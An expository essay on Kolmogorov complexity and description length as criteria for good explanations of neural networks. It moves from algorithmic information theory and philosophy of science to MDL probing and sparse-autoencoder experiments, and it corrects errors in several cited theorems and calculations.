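The bit counts so far depend on a chosen format, such as a table or a list of gates. Kolmogorov complexity allows any format that a computer can decode. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed universal computer. Switching to another universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a fixed-length program can make one computer simulate the other.

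No program can compute K for every object. Suppose one could. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is above a trillion bits. The second program would contain only the first program, the number, and a simple loop, so it would be much shorter than a trillion bits. (If it weren't, we could choose a larger number.) But it would print a string that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction. We can therefore show that an object is simple by finding a short program for it, but no general method can show that we have found the shortest.

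Andrey Kolmogorov also proposed a way to examine the two parts of a code separately. Take a string x, such as a table of outputs, and a budget of α bits. An explanation is now a set S of strings that includes x. The structure function gives the fewest bits that can remain when the explanation stays within the budget:

h_x(α) = the smallest log2|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

If the description of S can use only a few bits, S has to be something like the set of all strings as long as x. This is the empty explanation, and picking x out of the set takes as many bits as x has. If the description can use about K(x) bits, S can contain x alone, and no more bits are needed to pick it out.

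How the remainder shrinks between these ends depends on how much structure the data have. For the 20-input equality function, it falls from 1,048,576 bits to zero once the budget fits a short program for the function. For a random table, each extra bit of explanation removes only about one bit from the remainder, so the empty explanation, the full table and every partial table have nearly the same total length. It makes sense to break this tie in favour of the shortest explanation, because a longer one only copies noise.

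Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, proved that the structure function identifies the best-fitting set at every limit on description length, even if none of the available sets is the true source of the data. They also proved that nearly any falling curve is the structure function of some string, so there is no general law about how quickly the fit improves as an explanation gets longer.

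### Rao's limits on simple explanations

Rao studies a similar curve, which relates the error of the best explanation to its Kolmogorov complexity. An explanation here is a function that approximates the model's function. The main theorem is that any explanation simpler than the model by more than a constant must differ from the model on at least one input.

This is true almost by definition, because two functions that agree on every input are the same function and have the same complexity. The theorem also concerns functions, not the networks that compute them. A network with a billion weights might compute the equality function, and a small circuit would explain its behaviour without error. Rao's summary, that no representation simpler than the model can explain it perfectly, is therefore misleading if "model" means the network.

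In another theorem, Rao claims that for nearly all random functions with yes-or-no outputs, every explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The theorem is false as stated. We can store three quarters of the function's table and, for the remaining inputs, use whichever answer is more common among them. This explanation is wrong on at most half of the remaining quarter, or one eighth of all inputs, and it takes only about three quarters of 2^n bits.

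The proof's error is in its last step. For a single explanation, the chance of being right on at least three quarters of a random function's outputs is at most e^(−2^n/8). Rao multiplies this by the number of possible explanations and assumes that the product is tiny. But the proof allows explanations of nearly 2^n bits, and there are too many of those for the product to be tiny. The argument works only for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits, or roughly 189,000 bits for a function with 20 inputs. Even with this lower limit, a large random function is very unlikely to have an explanation within the limit that is right on three quarters of its outputs.

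Rao also considers smooth functions, whose outputs change by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. We can approximate such a function by dividing the input space into cubes and recording one value for each. With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, Rao's formula gives 64 cubes for two inputs between 0 and 1, and about a trillion for ten. That many cubes is always enough, but a constant function needs only one value, so Rao's matching lower limit for every smooth function is false. Having many inputs doesn't by itself make a smooth function hard to explain, though some functions with many inputs may be.

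Rao concludes from these results that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible error. The main theorem supports this only if an error on a single input counts as non-negligible. For example, a function might equal the 20-input equality function except on 100 random inputs. No short explanation of it is correct on every input, but the 304-bit circuit is correct on 99.99% of them. A regulator might accept that error rate, or might reject it if the exceptions were the dangerous cases, but the theorem doesn't help with that decision.

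### A limit on completely faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang prove a limit that also covers models with random outputs, such as chatbots. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives output y on input x. A completely faithful explanation e has to be enough for a fixed program, the interpreter, to calculate these probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. If L(e) is its length in bits and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, then

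log2(1/Q(y|x)) + L(e) + 2 log2(L(e) + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

The proof builds a two-part code for y:

1. The first part is the explanation, from which the interpreter calculates the model's probabilities.
2. A standard code uses these probabilities to write y in about log2(1/Q(y|x)) bits, so outputs that the model considers likely take few bits.
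3. Together with a fixed decoder, the two parts form a program that produces y from x. They can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

The extra logarithm lets the decoder determine where the explanation ends. Suzuki and Wang average the inequality over the inputs and outputs that occur when the model is in use. If the right outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long. They conclude that when the environment is complex and the model performs well, an explanation cannot be both completely faithful and interpretable. They treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability.

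The inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. C(y|x) can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant, because a program can contain y itself. For an answer of 1,000 characters at 7 bits each, the theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than 7,000 bits, which is about the length of the answer and short enough for a person to read.

Suppose a model has memorised a million people's phone numbers. A random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, so the explanation of one answer must contain about 33 bits. A full explanation of the model must contain all the numbers, about 33 million bits. But the theorem gives this stronger limit only if we treat the whole directory as a single output. Appending internal states to the output could also raise the limit, because the states may take many more bits than the answer.

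The negative constant, which includes three times the length of the interpreter, also weakens the theorem. The interpreter might be short for explanations in a simple formal language, but a program that turns explanations in ordinary English into exact probabilities would probably be very long. The theorem would then place no limit on explanations of short answers.

Suzuki and Wang point out that the result depends on measuring the complexity of individual outputs. If we replace that measure with entropy, the average unpredictability of outputs given the input, the inequality holds even for an explanation of zero length. In the phone example, entropy is zero because each person has exactly one number, although the numbers themselves are complex. They prove that the gap between the two measures can be arbitrarily large.

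The theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work. They advise explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Even without the theorem, the length of a completely faithful explanation is a good reason to do this. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters are one such explanation, and at 4 bits per parameter they take 28 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night could read about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights once would take about seven years.

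## Arguments over whether a shorter explanation is a better one

We can score an explanation by counting its bits, but we still need a reason to prefer a lower score. Philosophers of science were arguing about this long before anyone tried to interpret a neural network.

### Explaining many facts with few assumptions

In "Explanation and Scientific Understanding" (1974), Michael Friedman asked what we gain by explaining one law with another that we can't explain either. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. From this we can derive several gas laws, including how pressure depends on volume and how fast gases diffuse. We still have to accept that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, but before the theory we had to accept every gas law separately. Friedman held that we understand the world better when we have to take fewer independent facts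 as given.

Friedman's account needs a way to count facts, but we can turn any two laws into one by joining them with "and". His rule was that a statement counts as more than one fact if we could have grounds for accepting one part that are not also grounds for accepting the rest. Philip Kitcher soon objected that this rules out ordinary explanations that combine several independent laws.

Kitcher's own account, in "Explanatory Unification" (1981) and a longer essay of 1989, is based on counting patterns of argument. A pattern is a derivation with blanks and instructions for filling them. In one pattern from Newtonian mechanics, we list the forces on a body, set their sum equal to mass times acceleration, and solve for the path, whether the body is a pendulum or a planet. The best set has few patterns, strictly limits what can go in the blanks, and lets us derive many accepted statements.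 A derivation explains its conclusion if it follows a pattern in this set.

The circuit for the 20-input equality function is a small example of what both philosophers admired, though neither measured explanations in bits. The circuit uses one kind of gate nineteen times, while the table lists more than a million outputs without showing how they are related.

### Patterns as compression

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett measured the length of descriptions in bits. He printed several frames of 900 dots, all made by the same recipe of alternating black and white blocks but with different amounts of noise. Listing a frame's dots one by one takes 900 bits. Dennett proposed that a pattern is really present in some data if the data has a description shorter than such a list, whether or not anyone has found it.

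This lets a pattern be real despite having exceptions. By our count, if noise flips 10% of the dots, correcting the blocks takes about 420 bits. Not counting the few bits that state the recipe, the pattern still saves more than half of the 900-bit list. At 25% noise the corrections take about 730 bits. At 50% they take all 900, so there is no pattern left.

Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs, which he saw as patterns in behaviour. He accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which observer was right. If this also holds for networks, two different circuits could both be real patterns in one network's behaviour.

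In "Understanding as Compression" (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed that, roughly, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter representation. On this account, someone who has memorised the table for the equality function understands the function less well than someone who knows the rule, even though both can answer the same questions.

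*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) accepts the link between understanding and compression but points out that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. It concludes that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what makes a compression helpful, which is what we had hoped to learn by measuring length.

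### Compression and the direction of cause

A short description could also be valuable because it reveals causes. When two variables X and Y are correlated, tests of statistical independence can't determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Janzing and Schölkopf propose comparing how simple the description is for each causal direction in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008).

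In their example, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

Y = μ + λX + noise,

where the noise follows a bell curve of width σ. If X causes Y, we need to describe a fair coin and a rule with three numbers, μ, λ and σ. If Y causes X, we first have to describe the distribution of Y, which has two humps when λ is large enough compared with σ. This already takes all three numbers. We then need the probability of X for each value of Y, which works out as

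P(X = 1 | y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2λ(y − μ)/σ²)).

This curve has a midpoint, μ, and a steepness that depends on λ/σ². Describing the two pieces separately at 16 bits per number takes 80 bits for the five numbers in this direction, compared with 48 bits in the other. The curve's midpoint and steepness also have to fit the humps exactly, and the hypothesis that Y causes X doesn't explain why they would.

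*Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) postulates that if a causal graph is true, the shortest description of all the variables together consists of a separate description of how each one depends on its direct causes. The paper also says this is difficult to test because we can never determine the joint distribution completely.

Janzing and Schölkopf's algorithmic Markov condition extends the idea to single objects, such as texts or genomes. For objects x1 to xn, written as strings,

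K(x1, ..., xn) = K(x1 | causes of x1) + ... + K(xn | causes of xn),

up to a constant, where each term is the length of the shortest program that produces an object from the shortest description of its direct causes. It follows that if two objects share a lot of information, one influenced the other or something else influenced both. But the shared information has to be complex. If two people write down the same 1,000 binary digits, we suspect that they communicated, until we notice that the digits are those of π. Similarly, two networks that compute the 20-input equality function agree on a million outputs, but because the function is so simple, the agreement is little evidence of a common origin.

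This work gives a reason to expect short descriptions to reflect causal structure, but it assumes that nature sets each mechanism independently of the others. I doubt this holds inside a trained network, because training adjusts all the layers together, and a later layer may be tuned to peculiarities of an earlier one.

### A language in which anything is short

An explanation's length depends on the language we write it in. David Lewis showed how serious this is in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He thought that the laws of nature belong to the summary of all facts that best balances simplicity and strength. But for any true theory, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. The short sentence "Everything is F" is then as strong as the whole theory.

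We can do the same with the 20-input equality circuit, which took 304 bits in a language with 16 gate symbols. We add a seventeenth symbol, PARITY, which takes all the inputs and returns 1 when the number of ones is even. Naming one of 17 symbols takes 5 bits, so the whole explanation now takes 5 bits. If we instead define the new symbol as a random function of 20 inputs, explaining that function also takes 5 bits, although its table contains more than a million bits.

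The usual reply is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The constant c is roughly the length of a translator between the languages, and it matters less as the objects become more complex. If a language has a symbol for one random function, the translator has to contain that function's table, so c is about a million bits.

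The constant c in the theorem can be arbitrarily large, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) observe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If one explanation is shorter than another by more than 2c in language A, it is also shorter in B, because each length changes by at most c. Smaller differences may reverse. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the circuit is still shorter than the million-bit table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that two circuits 20 bits apart will keep their order.

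Researchers can prevent the most blatant tricks by choosing the language before they see the model. At most 32 functions can have a 5-bit name, so a language chosen in advance is very unlikely to include such a short name for a random function. Researchers would still have many sensible languages to choose from.

Lewis's solution was to require the basic terms of a theory to refer to natural properties, such as mass and charge, which make things genuinely alike. This excludes F. For a neural network, however, it is unclear which properties are natural. PARITY needs a long definition if they are the weighted sums and thresholds that the units compute, but "even" needs none if they are concepts familiar to people. Researchers want to discover which variables are natural for a given network, so they can't assume the answer when they choose a language.

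### Patterns that fit everything

Kitcher noticed that his account was open to a similar trick. We can derive every accepted statement from the single pattern "God wants it to be the case that p; whatever God wants to be the case is the case; therefore p." Kitcher called such unifications spurious and proposed a test for them. We loosen the rules for filling a pattern's blanks, changing only which expressions of the same grammatical kind are allowed. If we can then derive any sentence at all, the unification is spurious.

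A two-part code handles this example without a special test. We can't work out from the pattern which statements are true, so we would still have to list them all, and using the pattern saves no bits.

Alignment maps are a harder case. The construction in Sutter and colleagues' proof matches a network to any algorithm that solves its task, and under the code, describing the map takes only about as many bits as a second copy of the algorithm. Kitcher's approach seems better here, because it takes into account that the same construction could have matched the network to every other algorithm for the task. Read strictly, though, his test doesn't reject the construction, which can't deliver just anything because it can't match an algorithm that gives wrong outputs. The test would have to come in degrees, so that a match counts for less when the same method could have matched more alternatives.

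### Economy without causes

James Woodward, whose interventionist account of explanation was discussed earlier, objects in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that we can describe things economically without learning what causes them. Knowing that an animal is a mammal lets us predict that it has hair and warm blood, but the classification doesn't cause either. The same equation describes a weight on a spring and the current in some electrical circuits, even though their mechanisms differ.

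Favouring the most economical explanation can also get the direction of causation wrong. We can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' positions next year from their positions and velocities today. The same pattern of argument gives today's positions from next year's positions and velocities, but next year's positions don't cause today's. Kitcher accepted that explanation and causation are linked, but thought our causal judgements derive from our best unifying theories. His view is less attractive for neural networks, because we can intervene on them to find out what causes what.

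Kolmogorov complexity has the same difficulty. Suppose a layer loses no information, so we can recover the state before it from the state after it. A program for the inverse needs only the program for the layer and a fixed instruction to try possible states until one produces the given output. The layer and its inverse therefore have almost the same complexity, although the network computes in only one direction.

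One answer to Woodward is to include the results of interventions in the data, as we did for the hand-built network. An explanation with the wrong causes then needs many corrections. Woodward could accept this, because the causal information comes from the interventions, and compression only measures how well an explanation accounts for it.

### Goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann show what happens when the data don't include such information. In their setup, an AI system tries to learn what a person wants from what the person does. The person's behaviour is a policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The system has to split π into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

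Suppose someone drinks coffee every evening and then sleeps badly. We would probably conclude that they want to sleep well but don't think ahead. Three degenerate pairs fit just as well:

| Reward | Planner | In ordinary terms |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces π whatever the reward | They want nothing and simply behave this way |
| 1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | They want exactly what they do |
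| −1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | They want to avoid everything they do and always choose wrongly |

More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI system already knows the whole policy. We might hope that the degenerate pairs are more complicated than the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are not:

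1. We can compute π from any pair that fits by running the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than π.
2. We can build each degenerate pair from π with a few short instructions. So none of them is much more complex than π.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest pairs possible.
4. From the intended pair, we can also build one with the opposite reward, −R, and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before using it. The two reversals cancel out, so this pair gives the same behaviour and is about as simple as the intended pair.

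The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a rigged language the intended pair could be the shortest.

Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ enough in length for a simplicity prior to separate them. The prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so if the two reversals add 10 bits, it favours the intended reward over its opposite by about 1,000 to one. It would still favour the three degenerate pairs over the intended pair if they are much shorter.

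Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the trivial pairs are much shorter than the intended pair. The intended pair would have to include the exact strength of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when asked again. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that separating goals from biases takes a lot of information beyond the policy itself.

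A critic could reply that if human brains contain something like goals and planning, the shortest program for human behaviour may contain them too. Extracting them might then take little extra information. People have looked for a simple way to do this for a very long time without success, which Armstrong and Mindermann regard as evidence, but not proof, that no simple way exists.

An explanation of a network also has two parts, the algorithm and the map, and we can move content from one to the other. An empty algorithm with a map that contains all the content resembles the person who wants nothing. Limiting the complexity of only one part doesn't rule out such explanations, because either the planner or the reward is trivial in each degenerate pair, and a limit on the trivial part doesn't exclude the pair. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs,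 but Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we could get around this requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

Reading an agent's program can show which explanation is right when its behaviour fits more than one. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think that her cards are better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. She calls in either case, although the rewards are opposite. If we could read her program, we would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. They add that this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. A neural network's variables have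 no names, so the alignment map has to supply their meanings.

### Short programs that take too long to run

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. In 1988, Charles Bennett introduced logical depth, the time that a program of nearly the shortest possible length needs to produce an object. A table of the moon's and planets' positions over a century is deep because it contains hardly more information than the equations of motion and a starting point, but takes a great deal of calculation to produce from them. A string of coin flips is complex but shallow, because its shortest program just prints it.

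A short program for a deep object may be useless as an explanation. For example, we could describe a language model's weights by giving its training code and random seed to a reader who already has the training data and can repeat the training exactly. If the code is 100 kilobytes, the description takes about 800,000 bits, compared with 28 billion for the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. But the reader would have to repeat the training to recover the weights, and would still not know how the model works.

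We can add a charge for time. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss two such measures, one that adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length and one that adds the number itself. Suppose that training takes 10^23 steps and that printing stored weights takes one step per bit:

| Description | Length in bits | Length + log2(steps) | Length + steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and seed | 800,000 | About 800,076 | About 10^23 |
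| Stored weights | 28 billion | About 28 billion | About 56 billion |

The logarithm adds only 76 bits for the whole training run, so the training code scores better on the first measure. The stored weights score better on the second, but a person can't follow either description.

Penalising running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs either. If the greedy planner can read the reward's program, it can recognise the policy inside and run it just once, rather than running it again to evaluate each possible action. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard complexity assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of people. They mention epiplexity, a newer measure meant for observers with limited computing power.

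### Whom the explanation is for

In *A Mathematical Philosophy*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on its audience, because people start with different concepts and want explanations for different purposes, which call for different degrees of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that we also have to choose how to measure precision.

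A defender of description length can build the audience into the measure. *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), defines conciseness as an explanation's length given a background theory. If the background includes the concept of an even number, the equality function has a very short explanation. If it doesn't, we have to count the definition of an even number too. Once we fix the audience, the length is no longer a matter of taste. We account for the explanation's purpose separately, by choosing which errors to accept and which inputs to measure them on.

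This works only if the audience can learn the concepts that the explanation needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider that a model might use "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. They propose a principle of explanatory optimism, whose weaker version is that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such systems. They think that interpretability research depends on it, but say that they do not argue for it.

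### Simplicity as one virtue among several

If length alone isn't enough, we could judge explanations by several standards at once. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such standards from the philosophy of science. They call them virtues and regard them as signs that an explanation is true. They also use them to judge a trivial explanation that every network has, the complete trace of its computation on an input:

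| Virtue | Meaning | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It makes the observed data probable | Yes |
| Precision | Its predictions rule out a lot | Yes |
| Falsifiability | An observation could prove it wrong | Yes |
| Consistency | It contains no contradiction | Yes |
| Unification and co-explanation | It connects observations with one another | No |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, a short description or a short program | No |
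| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that were unavailable when someone devised it | No |
| Being hard to vary | No small change would improve it | No |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | No |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. The trace is therefore a valid explanation but not a good one. It scores low on fruitfulness only if each input's trace is treated separately, because the network's weights perfectly predict the output for every new input.

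The three meanings of simplicity can also rank explanations differently. Counting parts ignores how complicated each part is, so an explanation with a single huge component would count as simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer measures based on description length or program length for this reason, though they say the right measure for interpretability is still an open question.

Being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter is away in the underworld. We could replace the characters or their motives without changing the prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitutions, and it also correctly implies that Australia has summer during the Greek winter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation E as hard to vary if small changes can't increase

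hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is its complexity. With complexity in bits and logarithms to base 2, this is the total length of the two-part code with a minus sign. An explanation is therefore hard to vary when no small change would shorten the code, and this virtue is much closer to compression than the table suggests.

Like the two-part code, it rules out the detour but can't distinguish the pairwise circuit from the crosswise one using outputs alone.

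Co-explanation is a poor target for a different reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as

log P(all the data | E) − the sum of log P(each data point | E).

Suppose an explanation of the four-input function tells us only that the network computes either that function or its opposite, with equal probability. Each of the sixteen correct outputs then has probability 1/2, and so does the whole correct table. The score is −1 − (−16) = 15 bits. If the explanation names the right function, every probability is 1 and the score is 0. The better explanation scores lower because every output is already certain, so knowing one can't make another easier to predict. Maximising each virtue separately would therefore be a mistake, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some virtues conflict.

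Their claim that simplicity is a sign of truth is harder to assess. The true explanation of a network can be longer than a false one, as the detour showed. Preferring short explanations will usually lead us to the truth only if trained networks usually work in simple ways.

### When a network contains an explanation to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect some simplicity. They claim that networks that generalise, or do well on data they were not trained on, contain explanations of their own behaviour. They argue that training data inherit regularities from the world, and that a network can generalise only by capturing some of these regularities in its internal structure. They call the ideal account of this structure the network's "ur-explanation". They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

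Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with an argument Putnam used to defend science. If scientific theories were far from the truth, their successful predictions would be a miracle. They apply the argument first to networks, whose success on new data would be a miracle if their internal states didn't correspond to anything in the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If an explanation were not roughly right, it would be a miracle for it to predict the activations at every layer and hold up under interventions.

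The first step is plausible. Suppose a network trained on 10,000 inputs of the 20-input equality function gets all 1,048,576 possible inputs right. It can't have memorised answers it never saw, so its weights must somehow capture the rule. But a network trained on random labels may only have memorised them, and we should not expect a short explanation of its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some networks rely partly on memorised answers or on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

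The second step is weaker because a flexible enough map can produce a good match without a miracle, even for a network with random weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but success on new data doesn't imply this. There are about 8 × 10^21 ways to build the 20-input equality function from nineteen equality gates, and a network that used any one of them would generalise perfectly.

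## Experiments that use compression to explain networks

### Description-length probes

An early use of description length was to repair probes, whose accuracy is weak evidence about a network because a complex probe can learn to compute the variable it is supposed to read. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov scored probes in bits instead. They imagined a sender who has to transmit labels, such as the part of speech of every word, to a receiver who already has the hidden states. One of their two codes works in rounds:

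1. The sender transmits the first few labels without using the hidden states.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch, and both sides then train the probe again.

If the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9, sending that label takes 0.15 bits. At a probability of 0.5, it takes a full bit. If there are 1,600 yes-or-no labels, and a probe on one network's hidden states stays at 0.5 until it has been trained on 100 examples and then reaches 0.9, the whole transmission takes about 330 bits. If a probe on another network's hidden states needs 800 examples to reach 0.9, the transmission takes about 920 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the variable was much easier to find in the first network.

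Voita and Titov found that code length separated real linguistic labels from random ones, and trained networks from untrained ones, more clearly than accuracy did. But a short code shows only that a label is easy to read from the hidden states. The gender unit in the parasite example would give a very short code for gender, although it affects nothing.

### Counting bits in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes which directions are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds them up to approximate the original state. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each one stands for a single concept, such as legal terminology.

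Training usually rewards an autoencoder for small errors and for using few features at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. They treat the autoencoder as a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the decoder once and then the active features for each hidden state. If L0 features out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, a hidden state takes at most about

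L0 × (B + log2 D) bits.

The logarithm is the cost of naming a feature, so a larger dictionary makes every active feature more expensive. For one layer of GPT-2, the formula gives these lengths at 7 bits per number:

| Description of one hidden state | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of its 768 numbers | – | – | 5,376 |
| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
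| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257^128 | About 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The autoencoder still has the shortest description after the correction. They admit that the comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, because it recovers only 93% of the variance in the hidden states while the other two descriptions are exact.

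The last row is a lookup table, and even a smaller one would score best. If the dictionary has one entry for each hidden state in a dataset of a billion tokens, naming an entry takes 30 bits, and the formula gives a total of 37 bits. The total is this low because the formula leaves out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues drop that term, arguing that the decoder stays the same size as the data grow, which is true of an ordinary autoencoder. The dictionary of the typical one above takes about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. The lookup table needs a new entry of 5,376 bits for every token, so it scores worse than the autoencoder when both parts of the code are counted.

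### Which dictionary the score selects

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the score on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and different numbers of active features, kept those that reached the same error on test images, and compared their description lengths. Rounding each feature's strength to about 5 bits hardly changed the error.

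The narrowest dictionaries had many active features per image, and the features looked like dots or small fragments of digits. The widest had very few active features per image, but specifying which ones were active took many bits, and the features looked like whole digits copied from the data. Dictionaries of intermediate width gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Choosing by sparsity alone would have selected the widest dictionaries.

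This result is appealing because we write digits in strokes. But the autoencoders compressed the images themselves, so the experiment had no network whose mechanism the strokes could be checked against. The test images showed that the dictionaries worked on new digits, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

The score also penalises some needless splitting of features. In large dictionaries, one concept often turns into many narrow features, such as dozens for the letter P in different contexts. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder could have one feature for each, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option always has fewer active features on average. Our figures for two cases show that it doesn't always have the shorter description:

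| How often A and B occur together | Features | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs, as if independent | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% of inputs | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% of inputs | A only, B only, both | 0.11 | 0.598 |

The bit count here covers only which features are present and treats each feature separately. The score favours separate features for A and B when they are unrelated, and a feature for the combination when they nearly always occur together. This seems reasonable, because the combination is then a regularity of its own.

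Minimizing description length also allows feature hierarchies that optimizing for sparsity discourages. If a sender transmits "bird" only after "animal", it doesn't have to send anything about birds when the input isn't an animal. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this always takes fewer bits than using separate features for birds and other animals, even though every bird activates two features.

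Besides shortness, their definition of a good explanation requires that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. They call this condition independent additivity, and a low bit count doesn't guarantee it. A decoder that simply adds up directions meets the condition, but a zip file doesn't, because the meaning of one part depends on the rest.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

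A dictionary might compress hidden states well because the text is regular, whatever the network does with it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Vectors for the input tokens |
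|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained in one variant, random in another |
| Untrained | Pythia's weights before training | The same |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

For each autoencoder, a language model described what activates each of 100 sampled features. The model was then shown text with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description alone whether the marks showed where the feature activates. This measures how well a short verbal description predicts a feature's activity.

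In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction errors were also broadly similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the trained version had an advantage, which fits an earlier finding that these scores separate trained from random single-layer transformers.

The control helps to explain the result because nothing in it marks the occurrences of "cat" as the same word. A random network with fixed input vectors still starts every occurrence from the same vector, so some feature can respond to "cat", and a language model can easily describe that feature. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, and found a difference between the trained and randomised networks that did not show up in the description scores. Features in the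 randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas those in the trained network spread over more tokens in later layers, as we would expect of more abstract features.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why random networks are so easy to describe. Language may already consist of many rare features packed into fewer dimensions, and random layers may preserve that structure. Alternatively, random layers may make their inputs look sparser. Experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both explanations, and the researchers do not choose between them.

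The bit formula from *Interpretability as Compression* would not have distinguished trained weights from random ones. Heap and colleagues fixed the number of active features at 32 and made the dictionary 64 times as large as the hidden state. By our count, with 7 bits for the strength of each active feature, every hidden state of the largest model takes about 800 bits whether its weights are trained or random. A more exact code, based on how often each feature is active, might give different lengths for the two.

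An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title is about the metrics instead, and the paper says that autoencoders may still find things in trained networks that random networks lack. A study of networks that read chess games suggests that they do, since autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be a special case, because useful concepts are often rare in language but need not be in chess.

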